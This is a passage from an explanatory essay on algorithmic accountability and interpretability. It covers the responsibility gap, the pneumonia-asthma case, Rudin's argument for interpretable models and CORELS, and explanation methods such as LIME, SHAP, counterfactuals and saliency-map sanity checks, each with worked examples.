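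Complexity also made mistakes easier to miss in Arkansas, where De Liban argued that a state that does not understand its own system cannot know whether it is working. In Houston, the way scores depended on one another would have hampered a teacher even with access to the code. Both tools were fairly simple by the standards of deep learning, and lawsuits are more likely to succeed where lawyers can find a definite error. With a large neural network, a court could order full disclosure, read complete records and still not learn why one applicant was rejected. The cases support dealing with secrecy and bad records first, because that is easier and often sufficient, but they offer little guidance on what to do when it is not.

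### Is anyone responsible?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) summarise the reasoning in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*. We usually hold people responsible for what a machine does if they control it and could have known how it would behave. Both conditions are weakened when a machine keeps learning, because its makers cannot predict what it will pick up from new data and its operators cannot control each output. If such a machine does harm, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame.

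One reply is that even the most intricate algorithm is a tool whose behaviour reflects the decisions of the people who design and use it. These decisions are easy to find in the cases above. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, and four years later nobody had completed a study of how well it worked there. Houston's school board set a target for removing teachers based on scores it did not check. In Arkansas, officials set the number of hours of care, although the algorithm determined how much one category received relative to another. All of these people could have seen that they were risking others' liberty, jobs or care without foreseeing a particular output.

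Other philosophers accept the gap and try to fill it. One suggestion is that a person of sufficiently high standing should agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, much as some makers of self-driving cars have promised to take responsibility for crashes. A more radical proposal is to hold the machine itself responsible. Critics object that punishing something that cannot suffer is pointless, and the proposal would also give the people behind the machine an easy way to avoid responsibility.

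Matthias's argument is strongest on blame, because it would be harsh to punish an engineer for an output that nobody could have predicted. But a lender can be accountable in Bovens's sense for a result it did not foresee. It can owe the applicant an explanation, a fresh decision and compensation, just as the law in many countries makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof that they were careless. The lender did control whether to use a system whose outputs it could not predict, and a forum can ask it to defend that choice.

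Lima and colleagues also worry that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after an opaque model has given its output, may direct blame at the wrong parties. People tend to assign blame by looking at the reasons behind an action, so a system that presents reasons for its decisions may itself seem blameworthy and draw attention away from the company that built it. Explanations can also make affected people seem to have more control than they do. If a rejected applicant learns that her short employment history counted against her, it may seem that she only had to stay longer in her last job, even though she could not have known this at the time and had no say in the rule. Lima and colleagues suggest that developers could exploit both effects to escape responsibility.

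Lima and colleagues infer that explanations would lead people to blame algorithms more, but the evidence is partial. They cite experiments in which people blamed algorithms for harm, in some settings about as much as they blamed humans, whether or not the algorithm provided an explanation. They favour models that people can understand directly, together with binding regulation that keeps responsibility on the developers, and do not conclude that developers should stop providing explanations.

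Affected people can be blamed without being given any explanation. After the coding error in Arkansas was discovered, state officials discussed by email what they owed to people who had received too little care. Some suggested that those who had not appealed against their cuts had given up their right to object, although the department had not known that anything was wrong. Another official replied that compensating them felt like the right thing to do.

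## Interpretable models and whether they cost accuracy

A lender can avoid using an unreadable neural network by choosing an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list the kinds commonly accepted as interpretable: decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions; if-then rules; and linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. They also write that developers sometimes give up some accuracy for interpretability. If the loss is large, a hospital that insists on an interpretable model will misjudge more of its patients.

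### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known case began in the mid-1990s, when a Pittsburgh research project tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes how the team used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11 per cent of whom had died. Each record gave 46 facts, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests, chest X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The team trained eight models, including a neural network, on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

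In one of the project's data sets, a program that searches for if-then rules found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project's neural networks, described this finding two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), written with Lou and colleagues. Hospitals knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than the average patient. The rule matched the records, but using it to decide whom to send home would be dangerous, because asthmatic patients at home would not get the care that had produced the good results. Caruana and colleagues give no admission figures to support this explanation, though it fits what doctors know about asthma.

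The rule learner's developers, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, warned in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that their data covered only hospital patients. Anyone who used the model to choose patients for home treatment would be assuming that people who rarely die in hospital would also rarely die at home. Cooper and colleagues made the same assumption, which fails for patients with asthma, because a trial that sent patients home at random would have been unethical.

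The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, and they had presumably picked up the asthma pattern too. The team could have corrected for it, for example by retraining them without the asthma patients, but nobody could inspect the networks for similar patterns. Caruana and colleagues give the imaginary example of pregnant women, who might also receive especially vigorous treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a linear model, instead. That model also linked asthma to lower risk, but through a single negative weight, which the team could set to zero or make positive.

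Crawford and Calo wrote in Nature that the system in this case "instructed doctors to send patients with asthma home". No doctor received such an instruction. The models estimated a patient's chance of dying, and the team noticed the pattern before using any of them on patients. Crawford and Calo also wrote that asthma patients were rarely in the records of people who had needed further care. In Caruana's account, the asthma patients were in the records, and their good outcomes misled the models. The accurate version is less alarming, but it still supports Crawford and Calo's wider point that a hospital's routines shape what a model learns from the hospital's data.

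### Adding up one patient's risk

By 2015 Caruana and his co-authors had a type of model that was more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. They called it a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, and it has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so its expected value, E[y], is the probability of death, p. The function g converts that probability into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds can take any value, positive or negative, so the model can build them up by addition. The constant β₀ is the starting value for every patient. Each fᵢ is a curve showing how much one input, such as age, adds or subtracts. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for two inputs together, and a developer can print it as a coloured map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no fᵢⱼ terms.

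The curves can take whatever shape fits the data. In the pneumonia model, the curve for age is flat up to 50, rises slowly until the mid-sixties, climbs steeply until 90 and then levels off. The software first fits a curve for each variable, then searches for pairs of variables that account for some of the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which brought the model to 56 terms.

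This example uses an invented patient, a 45-year-old man with asthma. The contributions below are also invented, though the starting value and the figure for age are close to those in the real model.

| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Starting value, β₀ | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.25 |
| Breathing rate of 24 a minute | −0.20 |
| Normal level of urea in the blood | −0.30 |
| No cancer | −0.10 |
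| Age and cancer together | −0.05 |
| Asthma | −0.40 |
| The other 50 terms | −0.50 |
| Total | −4.00 |

To turn the total back into a probability, the software calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^4.00) = 0.018

which is a risk of 1.8 per cent. If the hospital treats anyone below 2 per cent at home, this man goes home. But a doctor who reads down the table will see that asthma has counted in his favour. It has multiplied his odds of dying by e^−0.40, or 0.67. If she deletes the term, the total becomes −3.60 and the risk 2.7 per cent. If she decides that asthma should raise the risk and changes the term to +0.40, the total is −3.20 and the risk 3.9 per cent. With either correction, he stays in hospital.

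She can do this without disturbing the rest of the model, because the software sets each term to average zero over the training patients. Retraining the model without the asthma column would be less precise, since related inputs such as wheezing could take over part of its effect. But doctors have to supply the figure of +0.40 from their own knowledge, and nobody can check it against the records, because they contain no asthmatics treated at home.

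The other curves showed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients too received earlier or more intensive care. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape because the records gave a zero for the 91 per cent of patients whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured. The records contained no readings between 40 and 120.

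The project had also used readable models in the 1990s, but according to Caruana and colleagues nobody had noticed the problems with lung disease and chest pain. A readable model makes it possible to find faults, but someone with medical knowledge still has to look for them. The curves also do not show why risk changes. Risk jumped slightly at ages 67 and 86, and the researchers could only guess whether this reflected retirement, doctors' attitudes to very old patients or a quirk of the fitting.

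### What the readable form cost

Caruana and colleagues tested the additive models on the pneumonia records and on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died (or returned) than for a random patient who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

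| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Random forests and LogitBoost both combine many decision trees, which makes them very hard to read. The additive model with pairs beat both on pneumonia and practically tied with LogitBoost on readmission. Logistic regression fell 0.03 behind on readmission, so using only straight lines did reduce accuracy there, but a readable model with curves recovered nearly all of the loss.

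The readmission model is readable only in a weaker sense, though. The hospital recorded 3,956 facts about each patient, and the model had 4,456 terms, which is more than anyone is going to study. Caruana and colleagues instead ranked the terms by how much each contributed to one patient's risk, and usually fewer than 100 were relevant. This helps a doctor see why the model flagged a particular patient, but it would help less with checking the entire model for something like the asthma rule before anyone uses it.

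The table also includes no neural network. Caruana and colleagues write that on these pneumonia records the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them level with the best additive model or slightly ahead. According to the abstract of a 2017 AAAS conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the additive model is as accurate as the best of those networks.

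Another study from the same project gives little support for a large trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data from a different group of 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home, to predict death, severe complications or admission to intensive care for specified emergencies. A set of 35 if-then rules had an AUC of 0.851, against 0.863 for a neural network, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only 79 bad outcomes among the 686 test patients, the study could easily have missed a small real difference. People who believe in a large trade-off can point to the lower score for logistic regression, 0.774, but it did unusually badly in that test. It had scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients and did worse with 1,601, possibly because of the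 way the researchers selected its inputs.

Small differences in accuracy can matter when a model is widely used. Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2005 that American hospitals would save about $89 million a year for every percentage-point reduction in admissions of pneumonia patients from emergency departments. They concluded that researchers should look for the most accurate model possible.

But the tests did not quite measure the accuracy a doctor needs. In the main study, the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so the asthma pattern presumably held for them too. A model that had learned this pattern would score higher, and correcting it would probably lower the score while making the model safer. If a network beats a readable model by 0.01 on such a test, some of its lead may come from patterns that a doctor would have deleted.

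### Rudin's case against black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made an influential argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which Nature Machine Intelligence published the following year. She argued that developers of models for decisions such as bail or medical treatment should build interpretable models from the start instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. She called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her main claim was that complex methods often do no better than simple ones on properly prepared data whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or number of arrests.

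Rudin illustrated the myth that interpretability costs accuracy with a diagram from DARPA's 2016 call for research on explainable AI. The diagram shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, but its axes have no units and it is not based on data. Rudin had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included repair notes and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of those data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Larger gains came from reading the results, finding and fixing errors in the data, and training again, which is much easier with a model people can read. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team won a prize after submitting an interpretable additive model instead, and Rudin reported that black-box and interpretable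 models performed equally well on those data.

Rudin also objected to black boxes for reasons other than accuracy. A judge usually knows things that are not in the database, and a black box makes it hard to tell how much those facts should change the score. COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspected that many judges did not know this. Companies also have a financial reason to prefer opaque models, since few customers would pay for each prediction from a formula that fits on a card. She proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, a company that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

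Rudin acknowledged that readable models take more work. Someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable, and finding the best simple model is often a harder computing problem than training a complex one. She thought this extra work was small compared with the harm a flawed model could do in a court or hospital.

Much of the evidence comes from Rudin's own projects, and she wrote that she had not yet met a high-stakes problem that required a black box, though another researcher might have. Her definition of interpretability also varies by field and covers a spectrum. At one end are models that are only lightly constrained, for instance by a requirement that the output rise whenever a certain input does. Her argument is strongest for models that somebody can check by hand, because counting lightly constrained models as interpretable makes it easier to find an accurate one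 but gives a defendant or patient less benefit from it.

### Three rules for predicting rearrest

Rudin's most striking example is of that kind. It is a rule list, a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top until one applies. She and her colleagues produced it with an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), using data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

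1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so the algorithm uses mathematical theorems to discard large groups of lists that cannot contain the best one. On the Florida data it found the best list, and proved that it was the best, in under a minute.

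Rudin reported that these three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms on the Broward County data. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College reached a similar conclusion in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They recruited 400 people online, showed each one short descriptions of 50 Broward County defendants and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The majority of the 20 answers for each defendant was right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. A logistic regression using only age and number of previous convictions also scored about 67 per cent.

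The company behind COMPAS, by then renamed equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described the risk score as using 137 inputs, when most of these assessed an offender's needs and did not affect the score. It also objected that they had not tested their models on an independent sample. The second objection is partly fair, because a model fitted in Broward County may be less accurate elsewhere. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, some of whom worked for the federal courts' administrative office, published a reply that interpreted the results more favourably to COMPAS, stressing that it had been more accurate than individual participants and about as accurate as a group of 20.

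The correction about inputs weakens another of Rudin's arguments. She calculated that if typists make a mistake in 1 per cent of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one. For 130 entries, the share is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73 per cent. But a mistake changes the risk score only if the score uses that entry. If the score used ten entries, just under 10 per cent of forms would contain a mistake that could affect it.

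None of the replies explains why the developers of a commercial tool could not clearly beat predictions made from two inputs. The three rules match COMPAS, but this does not directly show that complexity is useless, because COMPAS may be secret without being complex. Rudin thought its documentation indicated that people could interpret it if the company disclosed it. She cited other research in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well. The records probably do not contain enough information to do much better, because whether someone is arrested again depends heavily on what happens to them after release and on where the police patrol.

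A readable rule can still be objectionable. The first rule predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. But a defendant can see the rule and argue against it, which Loomis could not do with COMPAS.

### Many models that are equally good

Rudin offered a general reason to expect accurate simple models, based on what she and others call the Rashomon set. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model whose loss, meaning its error on the data, lies within a small margin ε of the best:

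R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where L is the loss and f* is the best model. With limited and noisy data, many different models may fit almost equally well. If the set is large and varied, Rudin argued, it probably includes some that are simple. As a sign that large sets are common, she pointed out that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

She presented this as a theory that might hold, and it does not guarantee a simple model for any particular problem. Whether it holds also depends on how much noise is in the data. Rearrest is hard to predict, so even the best model makes many mistakes and a crude one can be nearly as accurate. When the inputs almost completely determine the answer, as in deciding whether a photograph shows a cat, the best model makes few mistakes and far fewer simple models will be within the margin.

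The pneumonia project is an early example of such a set. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues used each model to pick out the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then counted how many of them had died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other, although one model needed only nine facts about a patient and the neural network used all 46. But the models made different mistakes. The researchers compared five of them, each set to pick out about 60 per cent of the patients, and found 144 patients who had died although at least one model had predicted they would survive. Of these, 33 were misclassified by all five models and 58 by only one.

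Deployers should therefore have to defend their choice of model. If several models are equally accurate overall but disagree about an applicant, a lender cannot justify refusing her by saying that its model is the most accurate available. And if one of those models is interpretable, the lender needs a reason other than accuracy for choosing one that is not.

### When a simple form does cost accuracy

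Considering only readable models can never improve the best achievable fit to the training data, because a developer who considers all models can still choose a readable one. The restriction may still improve accuracy on new cases, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in a small sample that don't recur elsewhere. Whether requiring readability reduces accuracy on new cases depends on which effect is larger.

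It is easy to construct a problem on which an interpretable model predicts no better than chance. Suppose a disease affects exactly those people who carry an odd number of three genes, and half the population carries each gene, independently of the others. Knowing whether a person carries any one or two of the genes doesn't help predict their risk. An additive model with pairwise terms, fitted in the usual way, would therefore give everybody a risk of 50 per cent, although a decision tree with eight endpoints would always be right. With 20 genes, the tree would need 2^20 endpoints, more than a million, which is too many for anyone to read, but a neural network with 20 hidden units can do the calculation exactly. Few medical or financial problems are this contrived, but the example shows that a simple and accurate model does not always exist, so a developer has to test for one on the problem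 at hand.

Images, speech and text are closer to the contrived case, since whether a group of pixels forms an ear depends on many other pixels. Rule lists and additive curves over pixels are far less accurate than deep networks at recognising objects, and no comparably readable model competes with large neural networks at transcribing speech or answering questions in ordinary language.

Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision, and looked for interpretable components that engineers could build into a network. Her group added a layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. When it identifies a bird, for example, the network might find that the head resembles one stored example of a clay-colored sparrow and the throat another, and it adds up the similarities to choose a species. The network uses these comparisons to reach its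 answer; they are not an explanation constructed afterwards. Rudin reported that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from.

Showing which patches the network matched explains less than a rule list does. A birdwatcher can see the matched patches, but an ordinary deep network still computes how similar they are, so she cannot tell whether two throats matched because of colour, texture or lighting. A radiologist would have the same difficulty with a mammogram. She could see whether the network had compared the right piece of tissue, and reject a warning based on the edge of the film, but she could not check the comparison itself.

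### Whether people understand the simple models

The argument for giving up any accuracy to get an interpretable model assumes that people understand such models better. Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers often measured a model's complexity by its size, such as the number of rules or the depth of a tree. None of the work they reviewed included real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. Size is an imperfect guide, since experts in a field may prefer a larger, more detailed model.

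In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues used two public-policy problems to test whether interpretable models are easier to understand than black boxes, and whether they are less accurate. They asked people to predict a model's output, identify its most important input and say how well they felt they understood it. Participants did not understand the interpretable models better than the black boxes, and extra information about a model sometimes confused them. The study also found no direct trade-off between accuracy and how well people understood a model, so its results challenge both sides of the debate.

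Their study is a good reason not to assume that a printed formula will satisfy a rejected applicant. It is less relevant to the pneumonia case, where the benefit came from specialists who could examine every rule and recognise that one was medically absurd. They did not need to predict the model's output quickly, and most patients did not need to understand the rules. An applicant may also benefit indirectly if her lawyer's expert can work through a calculation, as the designer of the Arkansas care formula did in court.

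### Pretrained models for tables

Lending and hiring decisions mostly rely on tables of facts about people, and additive models still do well on such data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven widely used machine-learning methods on 20 tables and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

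A newer type of model may widen the gap again. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in Nature in January 2025 by Noah Hollmann and colleagues, describes TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a real table with known outcomes and a set of new rows, TabPFN predicts the missing outcomes in a few seconds without further training. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it beat all the earlier methods they tested by a wide margin, including the combinations of decision trees that had long been the strongest.

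TabPFN is more opaque than those methods in one respect. It computes each prediction from the whole table, using a large network trained on other data, and does not produce a separate formula for each table that someone could print and correct. A doctor who suspected an asthma rule would have to look for it by changing patients' records and watching the predictions, and would have no single term to delete.

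An opaque model's average lead in accuracy across many tables does not show whether a particular lender or hospital needs one. If the outcome is as hard to predict as rearrest, there may be little accuracy left to gain. In other cases, the opaque model may be more accurate by enough to matter to patients. Rudin's weaker proposal suits this situation, because fitting an additive model to a table of ordinary size takes little computation, and it is reasonable to ask a deployer that prefers the opaque model to publish both models' accuracy.

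## Explaining an opaque model's decision after the fact

A lender can give post-hoc explanations of an opaque model's decisions without simplifying or publishing the model. The usual tool is a program that feeds altered versions of the applicant's record into the model and measures how the score changes. But the explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately describes what produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in legal settings such an explanation may look like principled reasoning while concealing biased or arbitrary patterns.

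### One applicant and four scores

Suppose a lender's model uses only two facts, whether an applicant has a high income and whether she has a debt. The lender requires a score of 630.

| High income | Debt | Score | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 600 | Refused |
| Yes | No | 640 | Granted |
| No | Yes | 560 | Refused |
| Yes | Yes | 620 | Refused |

The applicant in this example has a high income and a debt, and wants to know why the lender refused her. The table shows the whole model, so readers can easily check an explanation method's output against it. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, the table would have more than a million rows.

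The effect of each fact depends on the other. A high income adds 40 points for someone without a debt and 60 for someone with one. A debt subtracts 40 points at a low income and 20 at a high one. So no single number captures the effect of her debt on her score, and much of the difference between explanation methods comes from how they deal with this.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. The software works in five steps:

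1. It divides the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email, patches of a photograph or facts about an applicant.
2. It makes many copies of the case with some parts removed at random.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a simple model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, so that errors on the closest copies matter most.

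In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, z is one of the copies, π(z) is the weight of that copy, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of words. The weight is

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

In the loan example there are only four possible copies. Suppose σ is such that the applicant's own record has a weight of 1, a copy with one fact removed has 1/3, and the copy with both removed has 1/9. The best fit is then

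g = 588.75 + 55 × (high income) − 25 × (debt)

so LIME credits her income with 55 points and charges her debt with 25. A very wide neighbourhood, in which all four copies count equally, gives +50 and −30. A very narrow one gives almost +60 and −20, the effects of changing one fact at a time. The lender's model is the same throughout.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models whose workings they knew. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions to tell favourable reviews of books and DVDs from unfavourable ones, and allowed each model to use at most ten words per review. On average, LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of the words the models had used, but these models were simple enough for people to understand without LIME. The researchers acknowledged that LIME may be unable to give a faithful explanation if a model is highly non-linear even for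 inputs close to the one being explained. The features LIME uses in its explanations can also be too limited. For example, a list of image patches cannot show that a model labels every sepia photograph "retro".

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to divide a model's output among its inputs and called the method SHAP. The calculation starts from a baseline case, switches the inputs one by one to the values for the person being scored, and measures how much each switch changes the score. The size of each change can depend on the order of the switches, so the calculation averages over every possible order.

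With the applicant who has neither a high income nor a debt as the baseline, there are two orders:

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 600 to 640: +40 | 640 to 620: −20 |
| Debt first | 560 to 620: +60 | 600 to 560: −40 |
| Average | +50 | −30 |

The two averages add up to +20, which is exactly the difference between her 620 and the baseline's 600. For n inputs, the general formula for input i is

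φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Since the number of sets doubles with each new input, software usually estimates the result from a sample.

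Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. An input that is missing from the case must get an attribution of zero. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall. With its usual weights, LIME breaks at least one of these conditions. In the loan example, LIME's simple model gives the applicant 618.75 points instead of 620. Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make a LIME-style regression return Shapley values.

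### The choice of baseline

The theorem applies only once someone has decided what a missing input means. In the calculation above, a missing input took its value from an applicant with neither a high income nor a debt. If the lender instead compares her with the applicant who has only a high income, the attributions change. Both have a high income, so that input contributes nothing, and the debt accounts for the whole 20-point difference. The lender could also compare her with the average applicant. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 605.

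| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither high income nor debt | 600 | +50 | −30 |
| High income only | 640 | 0 | −20 |
| Average of all four | 605 | +27.5 | −12.5 |

All three rows are correct, but each explains something different. The first explains why she scored 20 points more than someone else the lender refused, which doesn't tell her why she was rejected. The second explains why she scored less than someone who got the loan.

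Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo made a similar choice in a procedure for writing the notices that lenders must send to people they refuse. As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among these factors, and names the ones with the largest shares.

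*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that the many ways of applying Shapley values to a model give very different results, and that this makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless. Some versions give credit to inputs that the model never uses. This can happen when software guesses a missing input from the others, because an unused input then gets credit for carrying information about a used one. The paper proposes the version in the table's first two rows, which compares the case with one explicit baseline, and proves a uniqueness theorem for it. Somebody still has to pick the baseline, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that the criteria for doing so can be unclear. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which deals with neural networks for physics problems, recommends always reporting the baseline with the attribution,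 which a lender could do in one sentence of its letter.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. In their example, a loan applicant is told that the lender refused her because her annual income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

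To find such a statement, software searches for an altered record x′ that is as close as possible to the real record x and produces the desired output y′. It minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and d measures the distance between the two records. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. The weights stay fixed and the inputs change, as when Vedaldi's group reconstructed pictures. In the loan example, the software only has to compare a few rows. The applicant would have scored 640 and got the loan without the debt, and no other change to her record would have been enough.

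With more inputs, the result depends on how the software measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the law school admission test. They then asked what each student would have needed for an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. With ordinary squared distance, the software suggested raising the grade average to 8.4, which no student can have. Squared distance treats one grade point as equal to one LSAT point, although grades vary much less. Wachter and colleagues preferred

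d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies. This distance also tends to change few inputs. It left the student's grade average alone and suggested an LSAT score of 34.9.

For the two black students among the five examples, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged even though the same network was using it, so a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the network ignores race.

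### What the applicant can do with each answer

The counterfactual is the most useful of these answers for someone who wants the loan. It shows her which fact to change, or to dispute if the lender's record of her debt is wrong, and the EU's highest court has since looked favourably on information of this kind. She can test it by paying off the debt and reapplying, provided the lender hasn't changed the model. But the counterfactual leaves out her income, which kept her score from being much lower. It also assumes that everything else stays the same, and paying off a debt may use up savings that a real model would count.

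Attributions are a poor guide to action. An applicant who reads that her debt lowered her score by 30 points may expect a score of 650 without it, when she would get 640. If the lender required 645, she would pay off the debt and be rejected again. The attribution of −20, measured against the approved applicant, would have given her the right figure. Attributions are more useful to the lender, which can compare them across thousands of applicants and notice an input that has more influence than it should.

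### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

Explanation methods for image models often produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the model's decision. The simplest kind measures how much a slight change in each pixel would affect the output. Researchers have no set of correct explanations for a deep network to check these maps against, so they often judged them by whether they looked sensible.

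Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests that do not require knowing the correct explanation. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that explains the network should change as the weights are replaced. They ran this test on a large network for photographs and on smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, though it could only guess the labels of new pictures.

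Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. For a picture of a zero, Guided BackProp highlighted most of the digit even in the network trained on shuffled labels. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, and other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, so a viewer could easily have accepted the map even though its pattern of positive and negative values no longer bore any relation to the original.

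Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. A map that outlines a tumour may therefore show only where the tumour's edge is, not what the model based its decision on.

A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), challenged the tests. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), the 2021 paper argued that the results depend on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, almost any map will highlight it, whether or not the network has learned anything. Guided BackProp passed a revised test that used pictures combining several objects. The objection makes the verdict on particular methods less certain, but it does not justify judging maps by eye. A method can also pass because its maps change with the network's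 weights, yet still misrepresent what those weights do.

### When methods disagree

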